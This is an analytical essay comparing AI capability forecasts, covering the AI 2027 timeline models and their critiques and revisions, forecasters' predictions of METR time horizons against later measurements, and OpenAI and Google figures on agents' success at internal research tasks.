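| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder is 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference adds 28 months to the forecast if the doubling time is constant, but only eight if it shrinks, as it does under superexponential growth. Someone who accepts superexponential growth can therefore be very unsure what a superhuman coder requires and still forecast one before 2029.

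### Adding help from AI

Lifland and Jurkovic then let AI speed up the research. They attribute half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and AI accelerates only the algorithmic half. In Lifland's version, AI makes algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists. If x is the fraction of the distance already covered, the code calculates

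overall pace = ½ × (1 + 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x)

Without help from AI, Lifland's calculation puts a superhuman coder 41 months away on the superexponential curve, in August 2028, and 77 months away on the exponential. Both figures include four months to make the system fast and cheap enough. The formula for AI's help sets the pace of progress at 1.05 times the unassisted rate at the start, about 2 times at the halfway point and 4.75 times at the end, which shortens the waits to about 21 and 40 months. His full simulation, which drew the main parameters from ranges, gave a median of August 2027, 29 months after the start.

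In December 2025, the forecasters disclosed an error in the code. They had meant to apply the exponential growth only to the part of the speed-up above 1, which would have made algorithmic research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point instead of 3.06 times. They estimate that the mistake moved the median by about nine months.

### The gaps between a benchmark and a job

Lifland put more weight on the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts at the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, by scoring about as well as the best human could in eight hours. The forecasters then list what such a system would still lack and estimate how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, each gap represents. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave their own estimates. These are the medians in months:

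| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

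This method openly addresses the objection that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, but most of its numbers are guesses. The forecasters disagree most about work without automatic feedback. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so about three times. Lifland thought a system that could manage month-long projects would probably handle vaguer ones too. But he admitted that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while its effect on the real world had been smaller than he expected. His 80% range for closing the gap between tasks with and without automatic feedback was 0.8 to 45 months. METR's results of November 2026, in which models did poorly on tasks that need judgement, suggest that the gap was still open 19 months after the forecast.

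### titotal's critique and the changes to the model

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), published in June 2025 by a pseudonymous computational physicist, examines the forecast and its code in detail. Its main objection is to the superexponential curve, which reaches infinity after a time equal to T divided by the fractional shortening, regardless of where the horizon starts or what threshold it has to reach. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. On the superexponential curve alone, starting 60 billion times lower delays Lifland's threshold by only eight months.

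A curve that breaks down eventually may still be a good approximation for a few years, as titotal accepts, so the dispute is over the evidence for this one. Lifland and Jurkovic had offered two main arguments:

- METR's data showed faster growth after 2024. The critic answers that this could equally be a move to a faster exponential, or a temporary burst.
- For people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems to require less new skill than going from one day to two. The critic doubts this. An amateur with tutorials can often manage a week's job, while a year-long one needs real experience, and AI models have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from.

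titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's results to show how little the data constrained forecasts. Both curves fit closely, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. Moss later reached a similar conclusion with more data.

The critique also applies the formula for help from AI to past years, which implies that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic research by only 3 to 30%. The appendix presents a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used each forecaster's own range for the saturation date. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those ranges, and the team later agreed that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out.

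The chart that many readers saw, in a side note to the story, also had problems. It shows a smooth curve that reaches a superhuman coder in early 2027. According to the caption, each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, but the model used 10%. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, that change alone moves the point where the curve reaches infinity from 45 months to 30. The chart also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better. The model did not produce the curve, and the authors agreed that the curve did not represent a typical run and apologised.

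Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after comments from Peter Johnson. In the new version, growth starts out superexponential in only 25% of runs and becomes more likely to turn superexponential as horizons lengthen. Lifland argues that the case for such growth is stronger at long horizons, so the same odds should not be applied to a run that starts from a horizon of nanoseconds. He also replaced the fixed 10% with an uncertain value. Diminishing returns to research had the largest effect, adding 13 months to the result of the time-horizon method. The median for that method moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median for the benchmarks-and-gaps method moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

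Later measurements have not settled the argument about the curve. Assuming no help from AI, the constant and shrinking doubling times both put the 80% horizon at a little over 50 minutes in November 2025, but METR measured 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or 42 on its larger suite. The 50% horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the same rates apply to it, they give 16 and 29 hours respectively for September 2026, less than the roughly 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra.

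### What the authors meant by 2027

The authors never claimed that superintelligence would probably arrive in 2027. They called that year plausible, and even their forecasts for the earlier step of a superhuman coder were later. These were the medians in April 2025:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | 2027 | 2027 | no forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
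| Final judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The last row allows for events outside the models. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* explains that FutureSearch's forecasters added about a year because governments might intervene and AI companies might suffer setbacks or not make automated coding their top priority. The 80% range for Lifland's final judgement ran from 2026 to after 2050.

The authors have described the scenario as faster than their median but close to the single most likely year, which for most of them was 2027 or 2028. The median can be much later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In an extreme case, Lifland's estimate of the gap for work without automatic feedback has a median of six months, but the most likely value in the distribution he used is about two weeks. A scenario built by picking the most likely next event at every step will therefore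 tend to finish well before the median date.

Few readers would have noticed that distinction, because the year was in the title and the side note with the chart explained "why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027". Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. When the group published a new model with later dates, the news coverage led it to issue a correction in January 2026. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) trace their medians over time and find gradual shifts instead of a sudden retreat. To reduce confusion, they also changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions by default instead of Lifland's.

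### The AI Futures Model

The new model dates from 31 December 2025. It has three stages: AI takes over coding, then acquires "research taste", the judgement needed to choose promising experiments, and then improves itself with little human help. The model estimates how much coding humans and AI systems do together and how much this speeds up research. It tracks progress in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

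The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also has a new first milestone, the automated coder. An AI company has one when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is somewhat easier to reach than a superhuman coder, so dates for the two are not directly comparable. The new model nevertheless puts full coding automation three to five years later than the old one did, largely because it assumes less help from AI before that point. Lifland's own forecast was already closer to the new dates, because he had distrusted the old model and put his median at 2030 instead of its December 2028.

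The group has since revised its forecasts several times:

| Published | Milestone | Median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: late 2029 | Less help from AI in the early stages |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 | Faster growth in METR's time horizon |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 | Two new measures besides the time horizon |
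| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records the move in April and a similar shift in Lifland's forecast. By then the group estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. The model still used the time horizon to estimate when coding would be fully automated, so a faster trend led to an earlier date.

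### Grading the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each of the scenario's quantitative predictions a pace, where 1 means the world was keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means it was moving half as fast. Averaging across categories of predictions gave 58 to 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on the type of average, and they settled on roughly 65%. The individual predictions had a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse indicator.

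In AI 2027, the steps from full coding automation to superintelligence take up most of 2027. At 65% of that pace, they would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected an even later date, because growth in computing power and research staff would probably slow.

By July 2026 newer data had raised the figure to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70 to 90%. Part of the rise may come from a change in method, because the August grading dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing power and estimated AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. Among its other predictions, the scenario did well on the spread of automated coding in early 2026. It also did well on China's lag, which it put at six months and the group now estimates at about seven. It wrongly predicted that China's government would have merged the country's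 AI projects by mid-2026. The group also doubts that leading American companies have reached the level of security described in the scenario.

The average pace of 75% mostly tests the trend, because benchmark scores, data centres and revenue can all grow on schedule without AI speeding up research. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research, tests the mechanism, and it did much worse than the other measures. One critic noted that the authors themselves had estimated in February that uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. The authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. In August they said that they had also lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario, so part of the shortfall had existed from the beginning.

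### August 2026: coding speed and revenue

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reduced their reliance on the time horizon. They give two reasons that echo titotal's critique: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would do, and forecasters disagree strongly about whether the trend is superexponential. Their preferred replacement is uplift for software engineers. In a simplified version of the model, the part of the uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

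months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo assumed that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the gain over their unaided speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

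The formula avoids an infinite horizon but depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. METR's experiment had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because the developers who valued AI most were less willing to take part. Responses to a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 averaged 4. Under Kokotajlo's other assumptions, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and in September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

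The other new method extrapolates from revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guessed how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident, but the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before he set his uplift values.

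Kokotajlo's final median of November 2027 was a month earlier than the full model's because he also accounted for the scenario's 75% pace. Lifland set his median later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data. His 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The group also clarified that all these dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had left this unclear, and the authors had interpreted the question in different ways.

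### November 2026: back to 2027

Less than three months later, METR's study of Anthropic changed the forecasts far more than any earlier evidence. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had previously given this only an even chance before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

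They start from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. AI alone would then have sped up the pace by a factor of about 1.7, which they calculate is five months ahead of the scenario. In February, this mechanism had lagged furthest behind. Even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026.

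Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
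| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the least secure because it comes from keeping only the simulations that match an outcome that was very unlikely under the model. Those are the model's most extreme runs, and it would be safer to conclude that something in the model is wrong. The authors looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required an AI contribution of only 1.2 in May 2026, the filtered model gave a later date.

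Most of the other methods depend in some way on Anthropic's data, so they are not five independent confirmations. If the overall acceleration were 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at about 1.2. Much of METR's evidence is also unpublished, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who thought the report "is missing too much". The report says that it was published quickly and may contain modelling errors, but that these are unlikely to change the main conclusion.

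Others who take the same evidence seriously do not go as far as the group's new forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many forecasters were correcting for having ignored what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their internal progress. Naam disputes the premise, arguing that the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario's curve.

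## One-year forecasts compared with what happened

The AI Futures Project's dates for automated AI research are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. Other forecasters have predicted how far METR's time horizon would rise within a year or less, and METR has since published figures against which most of those forecasts can be checked. The errors are easiest to compare in doublings of the time horizon.

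### Cotra's forecast of 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, with 4 hours 49 minutes.

In March, she explained her reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She had rounded the record up to five hours and applied a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours. The exact long-run doubling time she cites, 212 days, would have given 16.4 hours. She raised the 20 hours to 24 because recent models seemed to be improving faster than the long-run trend.

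She worked out what the faster rates implied only afterwards. She also noticed that she had left out more than a month of growth by counting from the start of January instead of 24 November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The first column of results below counts from January. The other two count from November, the second to the end of 2026 and the third to September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

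| Doubling time | January to December 2026 | November 2025 to December 2026 | November 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 days (models since 2019) | 16 hours | 19 hours | 13 hours |
| 6 months (Cotra's rule of thumb) | 20 hours | 23 hours | 15 hours |
| 118 days (models since 2024) | 43 hours | 53 hours | 26 hours |
| 3.5 months (models of 2025) | 54 hours | 68 hours | 32 hours |

In the January column, the fastest rate gives 3.3 times as many hours as the slowest. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours spans a factor of only 2.7, so it does not even cover her uncertainty about the doubling time. She concluded that she should have set her median higher, and her 80th percentile higher still.

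### The revision in March

Five weeks after the forecast, METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The corrected figure of about 12 hours was already half of Cotra's median, with about ten months of the year left. Even if it doubled only every seven months, it would reach about 36 hours by the end of December, and doubling every 3.5 months would bring it to about 100. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours, if METR could still measure it.

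The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence by itself, because the bottom of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours, about the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take it literally and gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR expected 19 of the software tasks in its suite to take a person more than eight hours, and it usually ran a model six times on each. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four of them every time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would have taken a person weeks or months.

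Cotra doubted whether a horizon of several weeks would mean much. A team can usefully divide up a month-long project but not the repair of one small bug. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, AI agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Her colleague Tom Cunningham therefore suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. He thought horizons measured by one person's working time could start to grow superexponentially. Cotra expected dividing up projects to work only in part, since doing it cleanly enough for a six-month project might itself take two months.

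In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this was a little high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought the estimate was about right again. She no longer saw any solid trend she could extrapolate to rule out such automation.

### The forecast against METR's November figures

Faisal reported a horizon of roughly 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which is 0.7 doublings above Cotra's median and at her 80th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster should see results that high or higher one time in five, so this miss does not discredit her forecast. Any longer horizon that METR reports before the end of the year would fall outside her range.

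Her March guess now looks too high, because the horizon would have to double 1.3 times to get from 40 hours to 100. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a new model released at the end of December would reach about 85 hours.

METR changed its task suite twice between the January forecast and the November figures. Cotra had expected new tasks, because METR could not accurately measure even a 24-hour horizon without them, but she made no detailed allowance for the change. METR (2026) reported that the first change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, or 0.6 doublings, which is almost the whole difference between 24 and 40 hours. Cotra's median may therefore have been nearly right for the original tasks, but those include too few long ones to test a model like Astra.

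### Greenblatt's overestimate and underestimate

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, missed in the other direction in 2025. He had seen fairly strong arguments that progress would be very fast that year, especially in programming, because AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and starting much larger training runs. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025), he wrote that this might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by then. METR had just measured GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes (tdo, *tdko's Shortform*, 2025), which is 1.8 doublings short of eight hours.

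Greenblatt wrote that he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was "pretty plausible", but he gave no probability, so nobody can score the forecast. The phrase could mean 20% or 60%, and someone who thinks an event 30% likely has made no mistake if it doesn't happen.

Progress was faster in 2025 than in earlier years. He estimated that the horizon had doubled every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days over the longer record. He thought a single jump with OpenAI's o3 might explain the speedup, and he saw no sign of the very large gains he had considered possible. He lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%.

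After adjusting his expectations, he also forecast that the horizon would double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5, that gives about 11 hours for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, so the new forecast was too low by 1.8 doublings, the same size of error as in his eight-hour scenario, which had been too high. Using the later estimate of 214 minutes for GPT-5 reduces both errors to about 1.2 doublings.

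He thought it unlikely (about 25%) that models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success by the start of 2028, because the horizon would have to double every 96 days. The doubling time in METR's November update is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is much closer to 96 days than to his figure of 170.

### A panel's forecast for the 80% horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey on AI with a panel that includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their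 AI Timelines* (2026) gives the medians in the table, and the doubling times are calculated from them.

| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median year for a horizon of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | 2037 |

The experts and superforecasters may not have calculated a doubling time, but their medians almost exactly match METR's long-run doubling time of about seven months. By then, however, METR had published a much faster rate for recent models.

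On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The record had more than doubled in 18 days. The new record was above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year. Anyone who answered in the survey's last three days could have seen the figure, so some answers may reflect it.

The forecasters were less wrong than the speed of the miss suggests. METR's record rises only when METR publishes a result, so a survey taken just before a new record will look out of date almost at once. The 80% horizon is also very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 27 to 170 minutes. The top of that interval is 6.3 times the bottom, whereas the experts expected the record to grow only 2.3-fold by the end of the year.

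A rough estimate of Astra's 80% horizon suggests how much too low the panel's medians may be. The 50% horizon was about five times the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview, and almost 11 times for Opus 4.5 on the original suite. Dividing Astra's 50% horizon of 40 hours by those ratios gives 80% horizons of about eight hours and just under four hours. The lower estimate is only slightly above the panel's medians, but the higher one would mean that AI had reached in 2026 the level the median expert expected by 2030.

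### Earlier forecasts of test results

The institute had found larger errors in a tournament it ran in 2022 on existential and catastrophic risks. About half of the 169 forecasters were superforecasters and the rest were experts. In a post written with the institute, Rose Hadshar describes how they had four stages of discussion over four months, with incentives to be accurate and to write persuasive arguments.

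One of the questions was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. On this question the superforecasters score 0.95 and the experts 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would score 0.25. However, even an accurate forecast can score badly on a single question, since about one in 43 events with a true probability of 2.3% will happen.

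Cotra herself made the opposite error on benchmarks. In December 2024, in a survey by the forecasting group Sage, she predicted the results of five benchmarks for the end of 2025, and nearly all her predictions were too high. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which the best score rose from about 2% to about 24% a week after she answered. She expected the leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach only about $17 billion. It reached about $30.5 billion, though she suspects that the survey's starting figure was too low.

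### Direction of the errors

The table lists the time-horizon forecasts in order. Greenblatt's first figure was a scenario he took seriously, not his central estimate.

| Forecast | Predicted | Measured | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.8 too high |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 11 hours in September 2026 | about 40 hours | 1.8 too low |
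| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours by November | 0.7 too low so far |
| Cotra, March 2026 | over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours by November | at least 1.3 too high so far |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours at 80% by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | 0.1 too high in May, probably too low by December |

The forecasts missed in both directions. Forecasters who expected roughly the long-run pace to continue were too low in 2026, while Greenblatt's early scenario for 2025 was too high. AI 2027 was also too fast for its first year, when the AI Futures Project judged that events moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Greenblatt and Cotra both revised their forecasts in the direction of the latest surprise, and both revisions now look too large. Greenblatt slowed his forecast after GPT-5, just before a very fast year. After a single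 strong model, Cotra multiplied hers by more than four.

The choice of doubling time explains much of the error in 2026. Cotra started her time-horizon forecast from the long-run rate and missed. The rate for models since 2024 would have given 43 hours by her own calculation. She used the recent rate for the Epoch Capabilities Index forecast in her January list, adding a year's growth of 15.5 points to the record of 154 to get 169. Epoch AI's later data show a rise of about 14 points a year, so that forecast looks close.

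Cotra now thinks she would have done better to forecast the next year using only the previous year's growth. The same rule would have helped Greenblatt in August 2025, since a doubling time of 135 days gives a forecast of 17 hours for September 2026 instead of 11. But the most recent rate always does better than a long average while growth is speeding up, and it would do worse if growth slowed. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, using one year of data instead of six makes the typical error about 1.3 times as large for a one-year forecast and 1.6 times as large for a three-year forecast, so Cotra's rule is safer for predicting next year than for predicting 2029.

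### How little a few forecasts reveal about skill

The same few models determined the results of Greenblatt's second forecast, Cotra's first and the panel's medians, so these are not three independent tests. If each median is equally likely to be too high or too low, three independent forecasts will all be too low one time in eight, but three that depend entirely on how fast AI progresses in the same year will all be too low half the time. The forecasters also share information. Cotra works at METR, and Nikola Jurkovic, who helped write the AI 2027 timelines forecast, contributed to the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

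Testing whether a forecaster's ranges are the right width takes far more data. If results exceeded someone's 80th percentile 40% of the time instead of the correct 20%, it would take around 30 independent forecasts to detect this reliably, and METR's chart allows about one independent test per year.

Cotra's January list also contains ten yes-or-no predictions that are better suited to this. She predicted that AI would be able to do five tasks by the end of 2026, including organising a child's birthday party and solving the hardest problem in that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would still fail at five others, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. She was about 80% confident in each prediction and expected four in each group to be correct. Where nobody can run a proper test, she plans to rely on the judgement of friends who know the models well.

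## Success rates on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google

To judge how close AI research is to automation, forecasters need to know how well AI agents do the work researchers actually give them, as well as how they do on METR's tests. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have published success rates for such work inside their own companies. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these figures to argue that the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

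### How OpenAI counts tasks, human time and success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, covers tasks that staff gave to coding agents between January and July. "Staff" here means everyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The tasks come from their daily work rather than from purpose-built tests.

OpenAI used an AI agent it calls an agentic classifier to look for evidence of whether each task had succeeded. It excluded tasks whose outcome stayed uncertain, and dropped any point on its monthly chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need, whereas METR timed people on most of its shorter tasks. Excluding uncertain outcomes makes the records a little more like a benchmark, because tasks with a clear result are probably easier for an agent to check.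 The success rate across all the tasks staff delegated may therefore have been lower.

Success rates generally rose from January to July, but they included tasks on which a person helped. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows human direction and sets no success rate, so the frequent interventions do not contradict it.

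On 18 November the company published an update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, with a revised method and success rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so better models may not account for all of the rise in success rates.

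Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The rates are for August to October. Some rows are broad categories, while others are single kinds of task.

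| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | 25% |

In these records, agents seldom decide what to research, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output in September. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), some staff said that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review. The researchers who carried out the main training of GPT-6 Astra said that all of its central ideas came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the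 November report, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent.

### Google's chart and Naam's comparison

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model. It covers only one period, so it gives a level of success but no rate of growth. Naam compares both companies' charts with benchmark-based projections in four steps:

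1. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into 80% time horizons, using a rule of thumb that five index points equal one doubling. This gives a projection even for a model that METR has not tested.
2. He reads from Google's chart the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and gets about nine minutes.
3. He does the same for OpenAI, but first raises the success rates, because some requests were ambiguous or impossible and some failures came from faulty tools. The result is about 16 minutes.
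4. He divides the projections by these figures. The projected horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

Multiplying back gives projected horizons of 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 hours for Google. Naam took the index scores, METR's results and the companies' charts from other sources, but he estimated the size of the OpenAI adjustment and the readings of 16 and nine minutes himself. He also assumes that the five-point rule holds for models stronger than those it came from.

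That assumption makes a large difference. The ratios for earlier models suggest that GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is between just under four hours and about eight, which would be only 14 to 30 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Naam also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate, which Todd derived from Anthropic's version of the index, would make the gap more than 100-fold. Naam finds a gap of more than 100-fold for the original AI 2027 scenario too.

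Even a very large gap would delay a forecast by only a couple of years if the gap stayed constant. A factor of 33 is five doublings, and a factor of 41 is 5.4. At Epoch AI's rate of about 14 index points a year, each doubling, or five points, takes 4.3 months, so real work would trail the projections by 22 or 23 months. Naam accepts this arithmetic, and his argument therefore depends on the further claim that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart implies.

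### How success can double while the 80% horizon barely moves

METR's logistic curve shows how slow growth at 80% can be consistent with OpenAI's own figures, in which success on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. If we place each band of tasks at its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones, we can draw a curve for each month that passes through both success rates.

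In March, the odds of success were 0.30 for tasks of 2.8 hours and 0.15 for tasks of 5.7 hours. The odds halved when task length doubled, so β was 1. In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54. They fell only 37% over the same doubling, which gives a β of 0.66 and a flatter curve. The first three rows below are calculated from the two curves, and the last two are OpenAI's published rates.

| Human time for the task | March | October |
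|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 81% |
| 30 minutes | 63% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 46% | 63% |
| 2.8 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 5.7 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, a doubling every 19 months. Agents improved a lot on long tasks, which they had mostly been failing, but hardly at all on 15-minute tasks. A likely reason is that many failures on short tasks have little to do with length. For example, an agent that misunderstands a vague request will fail whether the work takes ten minutes or five hours.

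On METR's benchmark, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a post by a METR researcher, estimates that switching from 50% to 80% success delays an extrapolation of recent progress by only a few months. If the curve for real work is flattening, the delay could be far longer. Going from 16 minutes to an 80% horizon of one working day takes 4.9 doublings. That would take two years at the pace of OpenAI's 50% horizon, but seven and a half at the pace of its 80% horizon.

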